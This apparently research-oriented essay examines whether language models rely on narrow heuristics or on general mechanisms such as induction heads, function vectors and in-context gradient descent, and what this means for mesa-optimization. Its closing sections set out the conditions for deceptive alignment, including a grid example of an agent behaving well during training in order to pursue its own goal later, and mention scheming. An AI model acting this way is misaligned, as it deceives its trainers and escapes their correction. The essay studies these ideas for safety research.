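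The models were accurate when the two quantities were far apart and much less accurate when $M$ was near zero. This alone is weak evidence for heuristics, because an exact method with a little noise would also fail most often when the quantities were close. The researchers therefore used different kinds of information to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table gives the share of the variation in this preference that each prediction explained for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on metric lengths.

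| Information used | All pairs | Pairs that differ by a factor of less than 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact difference $M$ | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

When two measurements are close, two crude facts predict the model's preference far better than the true difference does: which measurement has the larger number and which has the larger unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first has the larger number and the second has the larger unit, so these facts favour different answers and the model's choice depends on which fact has more weight.

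The researchers also took the parts of the model's internal state that carry the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and replaced them with values from other questions. The answers changed as predicted more often than when the researchers targeted other quantities, such as the two lengths in a common unit. But this experiment doesn't show whether the model uses crude rules or an exact method. The researchers calculated the expected answer by adding the two differences, which sum to exactly $M$, so a model that added them precisely would also pass the test. The evidence for heuristics comes from the predictions in the table, and the researchers acknowledge that explanations they didn't consider might also fit.

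### Whether an induction head is itself a heuristic

"Heuristic" has a different meaning in each study. In the arithmetic study, a heuristic is a neuron's response to a particular pattern of numbers, so it is narrow. In the study of quantities, a heuristic is a cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone. Such a cue can be very broad. For example, "the larger number wins" applies to any two numbers in any units.

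An induction head is a heuristic in that broader sense, because its prediction is wrong whenever the text departs from an earlier pattern. A defender of the narrow-rules account can therefore reply that an induction head is another simple rule.

The reply is correct about simplicity, but it no longer includes the claim that the rules are narrow, which made the account reassuring. A model that relied on narrow rules couldn't cope with situations unlike its training data. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads can handle such situations to some extent, as long as the patterns early in a text are a good guide to what comes later.

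A defender can also fall back on the weak form, which always allowed rules to combine. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) gives a small example. A three-layer transformer learned an artificial task about chains of causes, using induction heads to continue the pattern in the prompt and a second attention mechanism to look up the parent of each value. According to the study, the two together simulated the program that had generated the data. Each part is a simple rule, but the whole isn't a list of memorised cases. If the weak form allows such combinations, we can infer little about what a whole model can do from the simplicity of its parts.

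### General routing into narrow rules

A general mechanism can also supply the input for narrow ones, as seems to happen in the arithmetic circuit. Only a few attention heads matter in this circuit, and each copies information from the position of one number or the operator to the last position. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a simple classifier can read the right answer at the last position only from layer 16 onwards, after the narrow neurons have become active. So the heads gather the parts of the problem at the last position, where the neurons compute the answer. The study covers only arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether these heads carry other kinds of information.

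Function vectors are a clearer case. The heads that select the task are general, though not fully, because their output depends on the prompt's format. The entries they select from, such as the capital of each country, may be narrow.

In a model like this, researchers could find general or narrow mechanisms depending on which part they remove. Removing the selecting heads would damage many tasks, while removing the association between France and Paris would damage one answer. Finding general heads in one study is therefore compatible with finding narrow neurons in another. The specificity objection still applies to such ablations, but it is weaker for function vectors, which also work when transferred to new contexts.

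A general mechanism that selects among narrow tasks could also produce some kinds of dishonesty. If a prompt contains ten questions with false answers, the model might select the task "answer falsely" in the same way as it selects "antonym". The output would be deceptive in the sense that it misleads, but the model would be doing a task set by the prompt and wouldn't need a goal hidden from its trainers.

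### What counts as a learned optimizer

Copying and task selection are not search, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights, and they call it the base optimizer. A trained model that is also an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below").

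"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by what happens inside a system, not by what the system achieves. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but doesn't search for ways to do it. The cap's designer did the searching. An induction head does a kind of search when it compares earlier positions and favours the best match, but it only finds a place to read from. It doesn't compare possible outputs by how well they would serve an objective.

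Hubinger and colleagues expected many models of their time to be networks of "highly-tuned heuristics". They also gave reasons why training might produce an optimizer instead, and one of these is the variety of situations that a model faces. In their simplified model, training has a total amount of optimization $P$ to spend, and there are $N$ situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can prepare responses to each situation in advance, or spend $f(x)$ on building a model that performs an amount $x$ of optimization itself whenever it meets one. The best choice is

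$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose the total effort $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$, the effort needed to build a search ability of strength $x$, is $10x^2$. With 20 situations, the best $x$ is 1, which leaves 990 for prepared responses. With 200 situations, the best $x$ is 10, which uses all the effort. The best $x$ rises because effort spent on prepared responses has to be divided among the situations, while an ability to search is useful in all of them.

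Induction heads weaken one argument for expecting mesa-optimizers, which is that language models are likely to learn search because they face varied texts and each situation needs its own response. An induction head applies one copying rule to any repeated pair of tokens, so it is useful across all these texts without searching for ways to reach an objective. A model can therefore get a good deal of flexibility from general parts that are neither narrow rules nor optimizers. Induction heads also count against the claim that models contain only narrow rules.

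### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers". But they had tested for copying rather than optimization, so they could have missed other mechanisms. They also called in-context learning an obvious way for hidden optimization to arise in the future.

Two studies with the same lead author did look for optimization. They asked whether a transformer can run gradient descent, the method used in training, on the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent improves a model by small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, then asks about 3. A simple model predicts $wx$ for the input $x$, and each step changes $w$ by

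$$\Delta w=\eta\sum_i (y_i-wx_i)\,x_i$$

If $w$ starts at 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the first step gives $w=1$, so the prediction for 3 is 3. The prediction rises to 4.5 after the second step and 5.25 after the third, and it approaches the right answer, 6, with further steps.

An attention head without the softmax can take the first of these steps almost directly. If $w$ starts at 0, the prediction after one step is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. The head computes this sum if it uses the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query.

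Given the same prompt, an induction head would use the softmax to average the answers it has seen, 2 and 4, with more weight on the closer match. Its prediction could never exceed 4, whereas gradient descent can extend the pattern to 6.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) trained a single attention layer without softmax on problems like this. The trained layer's predictions were nearly identical to those of one step of gradient descent, and so were its weights after a simple correction of scale. This layer received each input and its answer joined in one token. When the input and answer were separate tokens, the model needed two layers. The first layer learned to combine neighbouring tokens, and shortly afterwards the model's performance jumped to the level of one step of gradient descent.

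von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed another artificial feature. They trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. The items were lists of numbers, and in the simplest case a hidden matrix turned each item into the next, with some noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so memorising one was useless. The first layer again learned to join each item with the one before it, which the researchers identify with the first step of the induction circuit. The later layers did something else. Their internal states predicted the next item better and better with depth, as one would expect if each layer took another step towards a solution.

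The evidence is strongest for a single layer without softmax, where researchers can compare the trained weights directly with the theory. It is less direct for ordinary transformers, where models with three and seven layers made almost the same errors as the proposed algorithm did after three and seven steps, at every sequence length. The researchers tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers, so the match is impressive, but a different algorithm could produce similar errors.

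Von Oswald and colleagues call the result a mesa-optimizer and describe it as a toy model of mesa-optimization. It fits the 2019 definition only loosely. The process moves through possible values of $w$ towards lower error, but it doesn't try several values and compare their scores. No part of the network needs to calculate the error as a score, because the objective is already built into the formula for each step. A planner that predicts the results of several actions and picks the best would fit the definition much better.

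### Disagreement about real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results like these don't carry over to real language models. One of the theoretical constructions needs more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's matrices are far less sparse. The order of the examples also affects LLaMA-7B's output, but it doesn't affect gradient descent that averages over all the examples at once. They confirmed the model's sensitivity to order by giving it eight news-classification examples in ten orders. They also found that putting examples in a prompt changes the model's output differently from training it on the same examples.

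These results count against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to ordinary training, but they don't rule out a looser version, in which some heads run something like gradient descent on a small internal model and give certain examples more weight. Shen and colleagues also object that earlier experiments trained transformers specifically to learn from examples. The 2023 study by von Oswald and colleagues largely avoids that problem by training on next-item prediction, but its sequences are very unlike language.

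Another objection is that transformers trained on regression problems may memorise instead of running an algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) suggests this, citing evidence that they fail when the prompts differ from those in training. Such failures would count against the claim that the models find the exact best-fitting line, but less against the claim that they use gradient descent, which can fail in the same way. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers had tuned the step size for inputs between −1 and 1. On larger inputs, gradient descent and the trained layer got worse by the same amount.

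*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two views. A transformer may learn an optimization method that is general in form but whose details are tuned to the kind of data it has usually seen, so that it reaches a good answer quickly on typical prompts. Such a method would be a bit like a heuristic. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) extends the search for such methods to mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. It also cites work on simpler sequences in which induction heads estimate what comes next as well as the best possible statistical method, so near-perfect learning from a prompt doesn't show that a model is running an optimizer.

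It is also easy to describe a computation as gradient descent when the model isn't doing anything of the kind. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a prompt has the same effect as a change in the weights of the next layer. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a query alone, $a'$ its output with the examples in front, and $W$ the weights that come next. Then the change

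$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

gives $(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa'$, so the layer with altered weights treats the bare query exactly as the original layer treats the full prompt. If examples arrive one at a time, the altered weights change step by step, and the steps can take the form of gradient descent.

But the network never calculates $\Delta W$. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of added changes can be written in this form if the objective is chosen suitably. The 2019 definition concerns the algorithm a system actually runs, so the equivalence alone is not evidence of a mesa-optimizer. The trained layer from 2022 is better evidence because the theory predicted its weights.

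### What deceptive alignment would need

An optimizer inside a model would not necessarily be deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid, while training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent makes five attempts, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training makes it want A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts and B on the rest, it reaches B three times. An agent that cares about all five attempts and knows when training ends therefore does better by behaving well during training.

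The optimization that von Oswald and colleagues found does not meet the first condition. Its objective is to predict the current sequence, and it restarts from its learned starting point for each new sequence, so delaying that objective over several rounds of training could not help achieve it. The objective is also close to the one that training rewards, which leaves little difference for deception to hide.

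Induction heads and function vectors don't meet any of the three conditions by themselves, but a model that met the conditions could use them. If a document in the prompt described how training works, copying heads could move that information to where the model uses it. The model's objective, and its reasons for acting on the information, would have to come from somewhere else.

General mechanisms do affect two further parts of the case for mesa-optimizers. The first is whether training can find an optimizer at all. Training improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues worried that much of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before it helped. Induction heads show that training can build a circuit whose parts depend on each other, although a circuit of two heads is much simpler than a planner. The circuit's first step is also the first step of the gradient-descent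 mechanism in small transformers, so a model that has learned to copy already has one part of a more powerful way to learn from its prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to be more likely in systems that can save intermediate results and return to them. A language model that writes out its reasoning can do this, because it can read what it wrote earlier. Retrieval heads seem to matter for this, since removing them badly damages written reasoning but hardly affects direct answers. A search might therefore take place across many steps of written text even if no single pass through the network contains one. Studies of individual heads would show how the model looks up its earlier steps, but not whether those steps amount to a plan.

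The general mechanisms affect Carlsmith's argument less. If a scheming model needs a less brittle way of pursuing goals, narrow rules alone would be a poor basis for it, and the general mechanisms remove that obstacle. But an induction head's robustness at copying doesn't imply that the model pursues anything robustly. To support that claim, researchers would need to find an internal representation of an outcome, show that changing it redirects the model's choices across unrelated situations, and show that it survives further training.

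Someone who thinks deception is unlikely can drop the claim about narrow rules and argue directly that current training doesn't produce lasting objectives. This would be a better argument, because general copying and task selection are not evidence against it. But it needs different evidence, since the arithmetic and quantity studies show how models answer short questions, and neither tests for an objective that persists from one situation to the next.
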